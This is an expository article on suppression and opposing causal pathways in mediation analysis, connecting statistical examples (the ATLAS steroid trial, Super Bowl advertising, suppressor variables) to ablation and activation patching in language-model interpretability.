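# Opposing pathways and suppression effects in attributing model behavior

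## Net effects, pathways and interventions inside a model

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it is attribution, in which a researcher picks a behavior, such as answering a dangerous request, and tries to work out how much each part of the network or each feature of the input contributes to it. Some parts of a network push an output up and others push it down, so a small overall effect can be the sum of large opposing ones. Statisticians met this problem long before anyone looked for it in language models. They call it suppression or inconsistent mediation, and interpretability researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

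In an invented example, a language model assigns a score to an unsafe answer, and one feature of the request, such as expert vocabulary, affects that score by two routes. The feature raises the score by 0.8 directly. It also activates a component that produces refusals, which lowers the score by 0.7. The score is 0 without the feature and 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 with it, so the net effect is much smaller than the effect of either route.

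Suppose three researchers study this model. The first varies only the input, sees the score move from 0 to 0.1, and reports that expert vocabulary hardly matters. The second disables the refusal component before making the same comparison, sees the score move from 0 to 0.8, and reports that expert vocabulary pushes the model strongly toward the unsafe answer. The third cuts the direct route, leaves the refusal component intact, and sees the score drop from 0 to −0.7, so expert vocabulary appears to make the model safer. All three measured correctly, but the first researcher could not have calculated the other two results from the 0.1.

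Another model might have only one route from the feature to the score, worth 0.1, with no opposing route. From outside, the two models would respond to expert vocabulary in the same way. But if further training or an unusual prompt halves the strength of the refusal component, the score in the original model rises to 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, while the score in the simpler model stays at 0.1.

### Direct and indirect effects

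The net effect, or total effect, of a cause is the change in an outcome when the cause changes, summed over every route. A mediator is an intermediate variable that carries part of that effect, such as the refusal component in the example. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses it. "Direct" is therefore relative to the chosen mediator, and the direct route in the example may run through dozens of other components.

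In the simplest case all the relations are straight lines. MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in *Mediation Analysis*, a review of the method in psychology, write the model as three regression equations for a cause X, a mediator M and an outcome Y:

M = i₃ + aX + e₃

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

Y = i₁ + cX + e₁

The i terms are constants and the e terms are whatever the equations leave unexplained. Raising X by one unit moves M by a units, and each unit of M moves Y by b, so the indirect effect is the product a × b. The direct effect is c′. Putting the first equation into the second gives the coefficient of X in the third:

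c = c′ + ab

In the two-path example, the feature raises the refusal component's activation by one unit (a = 1), each unit of activation lowers the score by 0.7 (b = −0.7), and the direct effect is c′ = 0.8. The net effect is 0.8 + (1 × −0.7) = 0.1. MacKinnon and colleagues call a mediation model inconsistent when a mediated effect differs in sign from another mediated effect or from the direct effect. *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject* (2023) uses the term "competitive mediation" for the same pattern.

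Some standard statistical habits fail on such cases. The most widely used test for mediation, which the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out in 1986, begins by requiring a significant relation between X and Y. A net effect of 0.1 will often miss that threshold, and the analyst then stops before looking at either path. The test also requires c to be larger in absolute value than c′. Here 0.1 is smaller than 0.8, so the example fails that step however much data the analyst collects. Another common summary, the proportion mediated, divides the indirect effect by the net effect, which gives −0.7 / 0.1 = −7, or minus 700 percent. One old remedy that MacKinnon and colleagues mention is to take absolute values before dividing. That yields 0.7 / 1.5, about 47 percent, a sensible figure for the size of the path, though it drops the sign. (The degree of suppression, the share of that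 1.5 that cancels, is about 0.93.)

Path coefficients are enough for straight lines. Neural networks are not linear, and for them the definitions have to rest on comparisons between what happened and what would have happened. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, supplied these. Write x for the feature being present and x* for its being absent, and let Y(x, M(x*)) be the outcome when the feature is present but the mediator has the value it would have taken without it. Averaging over cases, the definitions are:

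Total effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Natural direct effect = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Natural indirect effect = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

In the two-path example, the three effects are 0.1, 0.8 and −0.7, as before. The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in a linear model, but they may not in a nonlinear one, because the mediator's effect can depend on whether the feature is present. The sum becomes exact again if the analyst measures the indirect effect with the feature present, as Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)). *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls this version the "natural indirect effect", while the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had called it the total indirect effect. The literature therefore uses "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. The difference between them is an interaction effect, which can't be attributed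 to either path alone.

Pearl's illustration has paths of opposite sign. Doctors suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis, but the pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis, so the indirect effect is protective. The net effect depends on how many of the women taking the pill would otherwise have become pregnant, so it varies with marital status and between societies. Pearl regards the direct effect as the more useful scientific quantity here because it stays the same across those settings. The two models above illustrate the same point, since they behave alike until somebody tampers with the refusal component.

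These quantities are hard to measure in people. To measure a natural direct effect, an experimenter would have to treat a patient while holding the mediator at its untreated level for that patient, and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But a researcher can run the same input through a neural network as often as needed, store every internal value, and overwrite any of them. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using single neurons and attention heads as mediators. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, and then measured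 how much of such effects ran through particular components. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, credits this work with popularizing causal methods in interpretability.

Vig and colleagues also found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) attributed this to how little the paired sentences differed. The effects may not add up in other settings.

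### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

Writers use "suppression" for more than one thing, and other patterns produce similar numbers. Four need separate names.

- A suppressor variable improves a prediction by cleaning another predictor. The weight of a person's clothes says almost nothing about body weight, but subtracting it from the reading on the scale gives a better estimate.
- In inconsistent mediation, one cause works along paths of opposite sign. In a hypothetical factory that MacKinnon and colleagues take from the psychologist Robert McFatter, intelligent workers make more widgets, but they also get bored, and boredom lowers their output.
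- An effect can differ in sign from input to input and vanish in the average. A feature that raises a score by 0.5 on English requests and lowers it by 0.5 on French ones has a mean effect of zero over an even mixture.
- Interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on the state of another. Pearl describes a treatment that works only in patients who also take aspirin.

Only inconsistent mediation involves opposing causal effects acting in the same case at the same time. The clothes have no effect on the body, and nothing counteracts the English request.

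A regression on observed data cannot separate a suppressor variable from an opposing path, because in both cases a coefficient grows or changes sign when the analyst adds a variable. In *Sense of purpose and internet gaming disorder symptoms among college students*, students with a stronger sense of purpose reported fewer symptoms of problem gaming, but the coefficient for purpose became small and positive once the analysis included self-control. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that purpose increases symptoms, since it could equally reflect how the questionnaire measured things or motives for gaming that nobody recorded. An opposing path is a causal claim, so it needs an intervention or strong assumptions in place of one.

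Work on language models is especially prone to cancellation by averaging, because the usual scores are averages. In a typical procedure, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) inserts each attention head's average activation from well-formed prompts into a prompt with scrambled examples, and records the change in the probability of the right answer. The head's "average indirect effect" is the mean of these signed changes over all prompts and datasets. A head that raised the probability by 0.2 on half of the prompts and lowered it by 0.2 on the others would score zero, the same as a head that did nothing. The distribution of effects over single prompts would distinguish the two heads.

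Whether opposing effects average out or appear as an interaction depends partly on what the analyst knows. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and protect against it in older people. An analyst who records age sees an interaction between age and alcohol, but if age is left out, alcohol may appear to have very little effect.

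### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

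An attention head moves information between positions by taking values from the streams of earlier tokens, weighting them by relevance, and adding the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP block works within a single position. Each of its neurons computes one number, its activation, from the current stream and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. Because components add to the stream without overwriting it, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared channel in which any component's output can influence every later component. Their five models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so the choice of unit greatly affects what an attribution looks like.

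After the last layer, the model converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often compare just two logits. In the indirect object identification task, or name task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Paul sat down, Ann passed the salt to". The right answer is "Paul", the name that appears only once. The logit difference is the logit of "Paul" minus the logit of "Ann".

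*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) prefers the logit difference to any other measure. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the logit difference is very nearly a linear function of it, though layer normalization, a rescaling step, keeps it from being exactly linear. A head that adds 1 to the difference therefore counts as 1 whatever the other heads do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both answers equally. Its main weakness is that it rises when the logit of the wrong answer falls. A change that damages the model indiscriminately can look like an improvement because it lowers the logit of a confident wrong answer, so the paper advises checking the two logits separately.

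Contributions to the logit difference have signs, so opposing components are easy to see, but they make it harder to show that a small set of components explains a behavior. If the heads in favor of the right name contribute +4 and the heads against it contribute −2, the net difference is 2. A researcher who finds only half of the supporting heads and none of the opposing ones also gets 2, and so appears to have fully recovered the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda called this an unsolved problem. One proposal is to compare whole output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and penalizes deviations in either direction. However, it also picks up many differences unrelated to the task.

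Researchers also use the terms direct and indirect effect when the cause is a component instead of the input. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures a head's direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adding a replacement, with the rest of the run unchanged. The indirect effect is the replacement's effect through later components, and the total effect includes both. If later components adjust to the loss of the head, the direct and total effects differ.

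### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input and seeing what changes. The three common replacements are zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over some set of inputs (mean ablation), and its output on another input drawn at random (resample ablation).

The choice of replacement value affects how much damage an ablation appears to do. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt a model. It can delete information that later components needed, or it can "spoof" them by inserting false information, so that the model treats the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Zero is therefore a doubtful choice, since a neuron's normal resting value may be far from zero.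 Li and Janson instead search for the constant that does the least damage. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the damage from this optimal constant was, for the median component, 11.1 percent of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0 percent of that from mean ablation and 17.7 percent of that from resample ablation. Since all four methods remove the same information, most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing. However, Li and Janson measure damage as the distance from the original model's predictions, which shows that a component matters but not the direction of its effect.

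The two-path example shows how much the measured effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose the refusal component adds −0.7 to the score when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and half of all requests have the feature. On a request with the feature, zero ablation raises the score from 0.1 to 0.8. Mean ablation fixes the component's contribution at −0.35, so the score rises only to 0.45. Resample ablation gives 0.8 or 0.1 with equal probability.

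Mean ablation of the refusal component lowers the score from 0 to −0.35 on requests without the feature. It raises the score by 0.35 on the other half of the dataset, where requests have the feature, so the average change is exactly zero. This happens with any component that contributes linearly to the score if the researcher averages signed changes over the same inputs used to compute the mean. The effects cancel in the average, as described above, but here the method causes the cancellation. Comparing requests with and without the feature avoids this problem. Under mean ablation they score 0.45 and −0.35, and the difference of 0.8 is the direct effect.

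A component in a real model is also unlikely to serve only one task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits, small sets of components that appear responsible for a task, for six tasks in five models. With one of their two selection methods, ablating the heads and MLP blocks of a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Sets of individual neurons were far more task-specific. If ablating a "refusal component" changes refusals, it may also change much else, so the experiment should include a comparison with other behaviors.

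### Noising and denoising

Activation patching gives more control, because the researcher chooses which piece of information to change. The method needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the activations, and copies one component's activation into a run on the other. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the result concerns only which landmark is named. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would instead pick out the components that track language. Mueller and colleagues describe the trade-off as high precision and low recall, meaning that a contrast between two prompts picks out the components that respond to it but misses others that the task also needs.

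By convention, the prompt that produces the behavior is called clean and its altered version is called corrupted. Noising puts a value from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behavior breaks, while denoising puts a value from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behavior returns. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, follows Heimersheim and Nanda in treating noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

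Denoising (patching clean activations into a corrupted run) and noising (patching corrupted activations into a clean run) can give different results. Suppose a behavior depends on a component C that becomes active only when A and B are both active. Denoising A or B alone has no effect because the other still has its corrupted value, while noising either one breaks the behavior. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behavior, and noising either one has no effect because the other is enough to activate C. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these cases.

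For the refusal component, let the clean request use expert vocabulary and the corrupted request say the same thing in plain words. Noising the component raises the score from 0.1 to 0.8. Denoising it lowers the score from 0 to −0.7, the same result as cutting the direct route, because in both cases the component is the only part of the model that responds to the feature. Both patches imply an indirect effect of −0.7. Noising strengthens the unsafe answer, so any claim that the component is necessary should specify that it is necessary for keeping the score down. *reward-lens* normalizes each effect by dividing it by the original difference, so 1.0 means the patch has removed the model's preference entirely. With an original difference of 0.1, the refusal component would score −7, the same awkward figure as the proportion mediated, because both divide by the small net effect.

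In a variant of the example, the refusal component lowers the score only when the signal from the direct route is also present. Noising still raises the score from 0.1 to 0.8, but denoising does nothing because there is no direct signal to act on. The difference is an interaction effect, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that noising includes it while denoising leaves it out. Denoising measures what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the pure indirect effect and use "natural indirect effect" for the result of noising.

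Path patching changes only what one component sends to chosen later components, so a researcher can test a single route. Attribution patching uses gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes in each activation, to estimate the effect of patching each component without rerunning the model for each one.

| Intervention | Question a researcher can answer with it | Result in the original two-path example |
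|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | How much does the feature matter over all routes together? | Score rises from 0 to 0.1 |
| Zero ablation of the refusal component | What happens if the component adds nothing? | 0.1 becomes 0.8 |
| Mean ablation | What happens if its output stops varying with the input? | 0.1 becomes 0.45, if half of requests have the feature |
| Resample ablation | What happens if its output reflects some other input? | 0.1 becomes 0.8 or stays at 0.1 |
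| Noising | Does the clean behavior depend on the component's response to this feature? | 0.1 becomes 0.8 |
| Denoising | What can the component's response bring about by itself? | 0 becomes −0.7 |
| Path patching, from the refusal component to the output | How much of the effect runs along this one connection? | 0.1 becomes 0.8 |
| Attribution patching | Roughly what would patching each component do? | An estimated change of 0.7, exact here because the example is linear |

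## A steroid-prevention trial with a helpful and a harmful path

Opposing paths also appear in trials on people. Adolescents Training and Learning to Avoid Steroids (ATLAS) was a program that tried to keep high school football players from taking muscle-building anabolic steroids. Linn Goldberg and colleagues evaluated it in a randomized trial published in 1996. The program weakened players' intentions to use steroids, one of the outcomes the trial measured.

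However, part of the program seems to have backfired. The program increased the number of reasons players had for using steroids, and players with more reasons had stronger intentions to use them. The increase may have happened because a course on steroids has to cover some of what the drugs do for an athlete.

The estimates come from a 2000 paper by David MacKinnon, Jennifer Krull and Chondra Lockwood, and Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, reuse them. Negative numbers are good news here, since they mean weaker intentions:

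Direct effect = −0.181

Indirect effect, through reasons for using steroids = +0.042

Net effect = −0.181 + 0.042 = −0.139

If the program had not changed the players' reasons, it would have lowered intentions by 0.181. The harmful path offset 0.042 of that, a little under a quarter, leaving a total effect of −0.139. A school deciding whether to run the program needs the total effect, while someone trying to improve the program would want to know about the harmful path.

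### How much cancels

For ATLAS, the proportion mediated by the players' reasons is 0.042 / −0.139, or about −30 percent, which leaves 130 percent for the direct effect. Although these figures add up to 100 percent, they are not shares of the program's success, because the two paths partly cancel and the net effect is smaller than the direct effect alone.

When the two paths nearly cancel, a small change in the indirect effect can also move the proportion mediated from a large negative number to a large positive one. If the direct effect is 1, an indirect effect of −0.9 gives a proportion of −9, and one of −1.1 gives +11. At exactly −1, the net effect is zero and the proportion is undefined.

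Sium and colleagues replace the denominator with the sum of the absolute effects, which for ATLAS is 0.181 + 0.042 = 0.223. Two measures follow from it:

Mediated magnitude share = |indirect| / (|direct| + |indirect|) = 0.042 / 0.223 ≈ 0.19

Degree of suppression = 1 − |net| / (|direct| + |indirect|) = 1 − 0.139 / 0.223 ≈ 0.38

The path through reasons makes up 19 percent of the combined size of the two paths (the mediated magnitude share), and 38 percent of that combined size cancels (the degree of suppression). Both measures always lie between 0 and 1. When the paths point the same way, the mediated magnitude share equals the ordinary proportion mediated and the degree of suppression is zero.

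The 38% is twice the 19% because each unit of the smaller path cancels one unit of the larger. The cancelled amount is therefore 2 × 0.042 = 0.084, and 0.084 / 0.223 is 0.38. With one direct path and one opposing indirect path, the degree of suppression is always twice the smaller path's share, and it adds new information only when there are three or more paths.

Sium and colleagues also simulated a case in which the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. They set the direct effect at 0.40 and the indirect effect at −0.38, which gives a net effect of 0.02 and a true proportion mediated of −19. They generated 10,000 datasets of 500 observations each. The estimated proportion ranged from about −13,800 to 24,300, with a median of −4.4, and the middle half of the estimates, from −10.7 to 8.6, did not include the true value. Estimates of the degree of suppression stayed between 0.65 and 1.00,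 with a median of 0.95 against a true value of 0.97. Some of this stability comes from the definition, which confines the measure to values between 0 and 1, and Sium and colleagues note that bounded estimates can still be biased.

A more serious limitation is that the degree of suppression depends on how the analyst divides up the paths. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a treatment changes a health risk by +0.60 through blood pressure, by −0.55 through inflammation and by +0.10 directly. The net effect is 0.15, the absolute effects add up to 1.25, and the degree of suppression is 0.88. If an analyst instead treats blood pressure and inflammation as a single path, "changes in the body", that path contributes +0.05. This has the same sign as the direct effect, so the degree of suppression is zero, even though the treatment and the patients are the same. Sium and colleagues therefore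 ask analysts to justify their division into paths and to report the signed effects alongside the two measures, which discard the signs.

### Tests that begin with the net effect

ATLAS fails a late step of the Baron and Kenny procedure because adding the mediator to the analysis increases the absolute size of the program's coefficient from 0.139 to 0.181. When the helpful and harmful paths are closer in size, the analysis stops at the first step because the net effect is not significant.

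That happened to a study of television advertising. Zhao, Lynch and Chen (2010), in *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny*, reanalyzed data that Zhao had collected on brands advertised during the 1994 Super Bowl. Each additional advertisement by a brand raised viewers' liking by 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, holding constant the number of other advertisements in the same breaks. But each one also came with 2.53 more of those competing advertisements, and each competitor lowered liking by 0.0208, an indirect effect of −0.0527. The net effect was 0.0043, with a p-value of 0.74. A leading journal rejected the paper because the data had failed the net-effect test. (Brands chose for themselves how often to advertise, so the causal reading is weaker here than in a randomized trial.)

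The procedure has been hard to replace. Zhao and colleagues counted 12,688 journal articles citing it by September 2009, and *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (2024) puts the figure at nearly 125,000.

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood's 2000 paper helped to loosen the requirement. It pointed out that mediation and suppression are both calculated by comparing the coefficient before and after the third variable enters the equation. The coefficient shrinks if the indirect effect has the same sign as the net effect and grows if it has the opposite sign. The growth of the ATLAS coefficient is therefore a reason to look for an opposing path, not to conclude that mediation is absent. Kenny and colleagues also revised the original procedure. *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject* describes the revision as letting researchers suspend the net-effect test when they suspect suppression. This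 doesn't help researchers who haven't thought of an opposing path, who will still see a small net effect and stop.

Zhao and colleagues drop the test. They check only whether the indirect effect a × b differs from zero, using a bootstrap, which redraws the sample thousands of times with replacement and recalculates a × b each time. If the middle 95 percent of the results excludes zero, they conclude that there is mediation. They call it "complementary" if the direct effect has the same sign as the indirect effect, "competitive" if it has the opposite sign, and "indirect-only" if the direct effect is indistinguishable from zero. Applied researchers have adopted these labels. *Influence of Service Quality on Process Quality and Customer Satisfaction* (2026), a study of house building in the Indian state of Karnataka, reports "competitive (inconsistent) mediation" and treats the proportion mediated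 as uninterpretable.

| Case | Net effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Proportion mediated | Mediated magnitude share | Degree of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | −0.139 | −0.181 | +0.042 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Super Bowl advertising | +0.0043 | +0.057 | −0.0527 | −12.3 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Housing in Karnataka | −0.678 | −0.815 | +0.136 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Two-path example | +0.1 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −7 | 0.47 | 0.93 |

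Zhao and colleagues also argue that the direct effect often reflects unmeasured mediators. In ATLAS the direct effect is negative, so at least one unmeasured mediator must have lowered intentions, and a follow-up study could look for it.

An indirect effect can be significant when the net effect is not, even if the paths do not oppose each other. Rucker, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, simulated studies in which a and b were both 0.4 and the net effect was 0.2. Among the 50-person samples with no significant net effect, 48 percent had a significant indirect effect. The indirect effect in these simulations was 0.16 and the direct effect 0.04, both positive, so neither cancelled the other. The test of the indirect effect was more sensitive than the test of the net effect. Showing that paths oppose each other therefore requires the signs and sizes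 of both.

There are also reasons to keep testing the net effect. Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, observe that randomization protects the net effect, but not the indirect effect, from unmeasured common causes. They also simulated data with a real net effect but no indirect effect, and looked only at samples where the net effect was not significant. In those samples, the rate of false findings of mediation was well above the nominal rate and rose with sample size. Researchers who look for mediators only after failing to find a significant net effect run the same risk.

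Even so, Loeys and colleagues would let the purpose of a study decide whether mediation analysis requires a significant net effect first. If the aim is to find out whether an intervention works, researchers should test the net effect first and name any mediators before they see the data. If the aim is to understand a process, they can skip the net-effect test but should show how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn the result. That seems right for ATLAS, where both questions matter and have different answers.

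### Exact cancellation

Pearl's example of the birth-control pill comes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, who used it in 1976 to argue against theories on which a cause must make its effect more probable. The pill can cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two paths are equally strong, women on the pill get thrombosis no more often than other women, even though the pill causes some of the cases.

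In an invented example, the yearly risk of thrombosis is 1 in 10,000 for a woman who neither takes the pill nor becomes pregnant. The pill adds 5 in 10,000 and pregnancy adds 10. Half of the women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and none of those who take it do. The risk on the pill is 1 + 5 = 6 in 10,000. The average risk without it is 1 + (0.5 × 10), which is also 6, so pill use and thrombosis are uncorrelated.

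This is a problem for causal discovery methods, which use the correlations in a dataset to infer which variables cause which. Many of them assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are statistically independent only because of how the causal connections are structured, never because causal effects cancel out. The PC algorithm, one of the best-known methods, starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes the line between any two that are independent, either outright or among cases that match on other variables. Given the invented data, it would delete the line between the pill and thrombosis and keep the lines from each of them to pregnancy.

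The pill and thrombosis are independent without adjustment for pregnancy, and under faithfulness that can happen only if pregnancy is a common effect of both. The algorithm would therefore add to its error by drawing an arrow from thrombosis to pregnancy, the reverse of the true direction. Comparing only women who are not pregnant would show that the pill raises the risk of thrombosis from 1 to 6 in 10,000. But the mistaken diagram also predicts a correlation within that group, so finding one would not expose the error.

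Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If 49 percent of the women not taking the pill became pregnant instead of 50 percent, their risk would be 5.9 in 10,000 and the correlation would reappear. This is a good answer for unlimited data, but with real data a near cancellation can also hide the correlation. A study would need more than 90 million women in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 5.9 and 6 in 10,000.

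The coincidence argument also assumes that nothing has adjusted the paths to offset each other, as a thermostat does. Cold weather cools a house but also makes the furnace run harder, so with a good thermostat, outdoor and indoor temperatures are almost uncorrelated. Training jointly adjusts the parts of a neural network to improve its output, so close cancellation may be less of a coincidence there than among unrelated causes in nature.

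### Unmeasured causes of the mediator

The ATLAS researchers randomized the program, so the net effect of −0.139 and the program's effect on players' reasons for using steroids both rest on randomization. They did not randomize the reasons themselves, so the step from reasons to intentions rests on a comparison between players with many reasons and players with few, who may also have differed in other ways. For example, a boy with a teammate who takes steroids might have more reasons and stronger intentions, without one causing the other.

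Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains why with an experiment in which some calculus students have weekly quizzes. The quizzes lead them to study more, and studying improves their grades. Students who love math also study more, and they do other things that improve their grades. If two students both studied 28 hours and only one had quizzes, the one without quizzes probably loves math more, because she studied that much unprompted, so she will probably get a better grade. Among students who study the same number of hours, having quizzes therefore predicts a lower grade, even though quizzes improve grades.

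Simonsohn's figures show how this can create an apparent opposing path where none exists. Suppose the quizzes add 5 hours of study, each hour actually adds 1 point to the grade, and the quizzes have no other effect, so the net effect is 5 points. Because of the math lovers, the regression estimates 2 points per hour, which makes the indirect effect appear to be 10 points. The estimated direct effect is therefore 5 − 10 = −5 points. An analyst would report inconsistent mediation with a degree of suppression of 0.67, although there is only one path.

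For the linear model, the size of the error has a simple form. Let U be the unmeasured cause, scaled to have a variance of 1. It moves the mediator by g and the outcome by h, and s² is the rest of the mediator's variance once X and U are accounted for. In a large sample, the estimates approach:

Estimated indirect effect = ab + a × gh / (g² + s²)

Estimated direct effect = c′ − a × gh / (g² + s²)

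The same error enters both estimates with opposite signs, so the net effect stays correct while the gap between the two paths can be over- or underestimated. In ATLAS the program increased reasons, so a is positive. If the hidden cause pushes reasons and intentions in the same direction, gh is also positive, and confounding makes both the harmful and the helpful path look larger than they are. If confounding explained the whole link between reasons and intentions, the indirect effect would be 0 and the direct effect −0.139. If confounding were even stronger, the true indirect effect could be −0.021 and the direct effect −0.118, and both paths would be helpful.

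A larger sample does not remove the bias from a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Loeys and colleagues simulated a treatment with a direct effect of 0.16 and no indirect effect, plus a hidden common cause that made the mediator appear to affect the outcome. The analysis produced a spurious indirect effect of 0.16, which was statistically significant more often in larger samples. An analyst can assume some correlation between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome, recalculate the indirect effect, and see how large the correlation must be before the finding disappears. Sium and colleagues present the published ATLAS estimates without such a check.

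Besides hidden common causes, other problems could distort the estimates. A player who has already decided to take steroids may come up with reasons afterwards, in which case the decision causes the reasons. The program may also have changed something else correlated with reasons, such as how much players knew about the drugs. And if the questionnaire measured reasons imprecisely, the estimate of the direct effect would include some of the indirect effect. ATLAS clearly illustrates how the effects of opposing paths combine, but it is at best suggestive evidence that this particular program had a harmful path.

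### Setting the mediator directly

Several of these doubts disappear when the mediator is an activation in a neural network. A researcher who overwrites the refusal component's activation sets its value, so anything that normally drives both the activation and the score no longer affects the comparison. For example, a request about explosives might activate the component and also lower the score by another route, but that route stays the same when the researcher holds the request fixed and changes only the activation. Within a single pass, the network computes the activation before the score, so the score cannot have caused the activation. The stored value is also exact, which avoids the imprecision of questionnaires.

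Disabling the refusal component also reveals its effect when the two paths cancel exactly. If the direct route contributed 0.8 and the refusal component −0.8, every comparison that varied only the input would give zero, but disabling the component would still raise the score by 0.8. With the pill, the equivalent would be to prevent pregnancy by some other means in both groups and then compare them.

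Researchers have these advantages only when they intervene on the network. If someone records a component's activation over thousands of prompts and correlates it with the output, the topic of the prompt can confound the correlation just as love of math did, and Simonsohn's objection applies in full. Intervening also doesn't remove confounds in the input. If the requests with expert vocabulary are also longer than the plain ones, the measured effect combines the effects of vocabulary and length, and intervening on the refusal component can't separate them.

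Exact measurement does not resolve other doubts about what the numbers mean. Overwriting an activation shows how the component affects the score, but the name "refusal component" is still the researcher's interpretation, just as "reasons for using steroids" may stand for something broader. The replacement value may be one the network never produces, and the component's effect may depend on what else is active. The researcher also chooses how to divide the network into paths. An attention head that appears to do nothing may contain parts that push in opposite directions, so the degree of suppression can be zero for whole heads and large for their parts.

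## Useful predictors that are unrelated to the outcome

In ATLAS, the program's coefficient grew when the analysis included the players' reasons for using steroids, which lay on a path that worked against the program. A coefficient can also grow when the added variable has no effect on the outcome and no correlation with it. The psychologist Paul Horst noticed this in 1941, when he and his colleagues published a monograph on predicting how people fare in work, school and marriage (Horst, Wallin and colleagues, 1941). According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), Horst called such variables suppressors because they suppress the part of another predictor's variance that is unrelated to the outcome.

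The standard example is pilot selection. A written test of mechanical ability also measures reading ability, which helps little in flying. If two candidates get the same score but one reads much better, the other probably knows more about machines. A selection board can therefore predict flying performance better by giving reading ability a negative weight.

Some retellings cite Horst's 1941 monograph as the source of the pilot example. Kim (2019), in a causal analysis of suppression, takes it from a 1966 work by Horst and describes the test as one of technical ability and the outcome as navigational skill. In Kim's version, verbal ability had almost no correlation with the outcome, while in textbook versions the correlation is usually exactly zero. The economist Horst Mendershausen had described a "clearing variate" with the same role in 1939, before Horst's monograph.

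With two predictors, and all variables scaled to a variance of 1, the regression weights depend on only three correlations. Write r₁ and r₂ for the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ for their correlation with each other:

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

β₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

R² = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂

R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. Suppose the mechanical test has a correlation of 0.5 with flying skill, the verbal test has a correlation of 0 with flying skill, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Then:

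β₁ = (0.5 − 0) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

β₂ = (0 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ −0.33

R² = (0.67 × 0.5) + (−0.33 × 0) ≈ 0.33

The mechanical test alone explains 0.25 of the variance in flying skill and the verbal test alone explains none, but together they explain 0.33. The verbal score accounts for a quarter of the variance in mechanical scores (0.5²), and that quarter is unrelated to flying skill. Removing it reduces the variance of the mechanical score to 0.75 and leaves its covariance with flying skill at 0.5. The correlation with flying skill therefore rises to 0.5 / √0.75, or about 0.58, whose square is 0.33.

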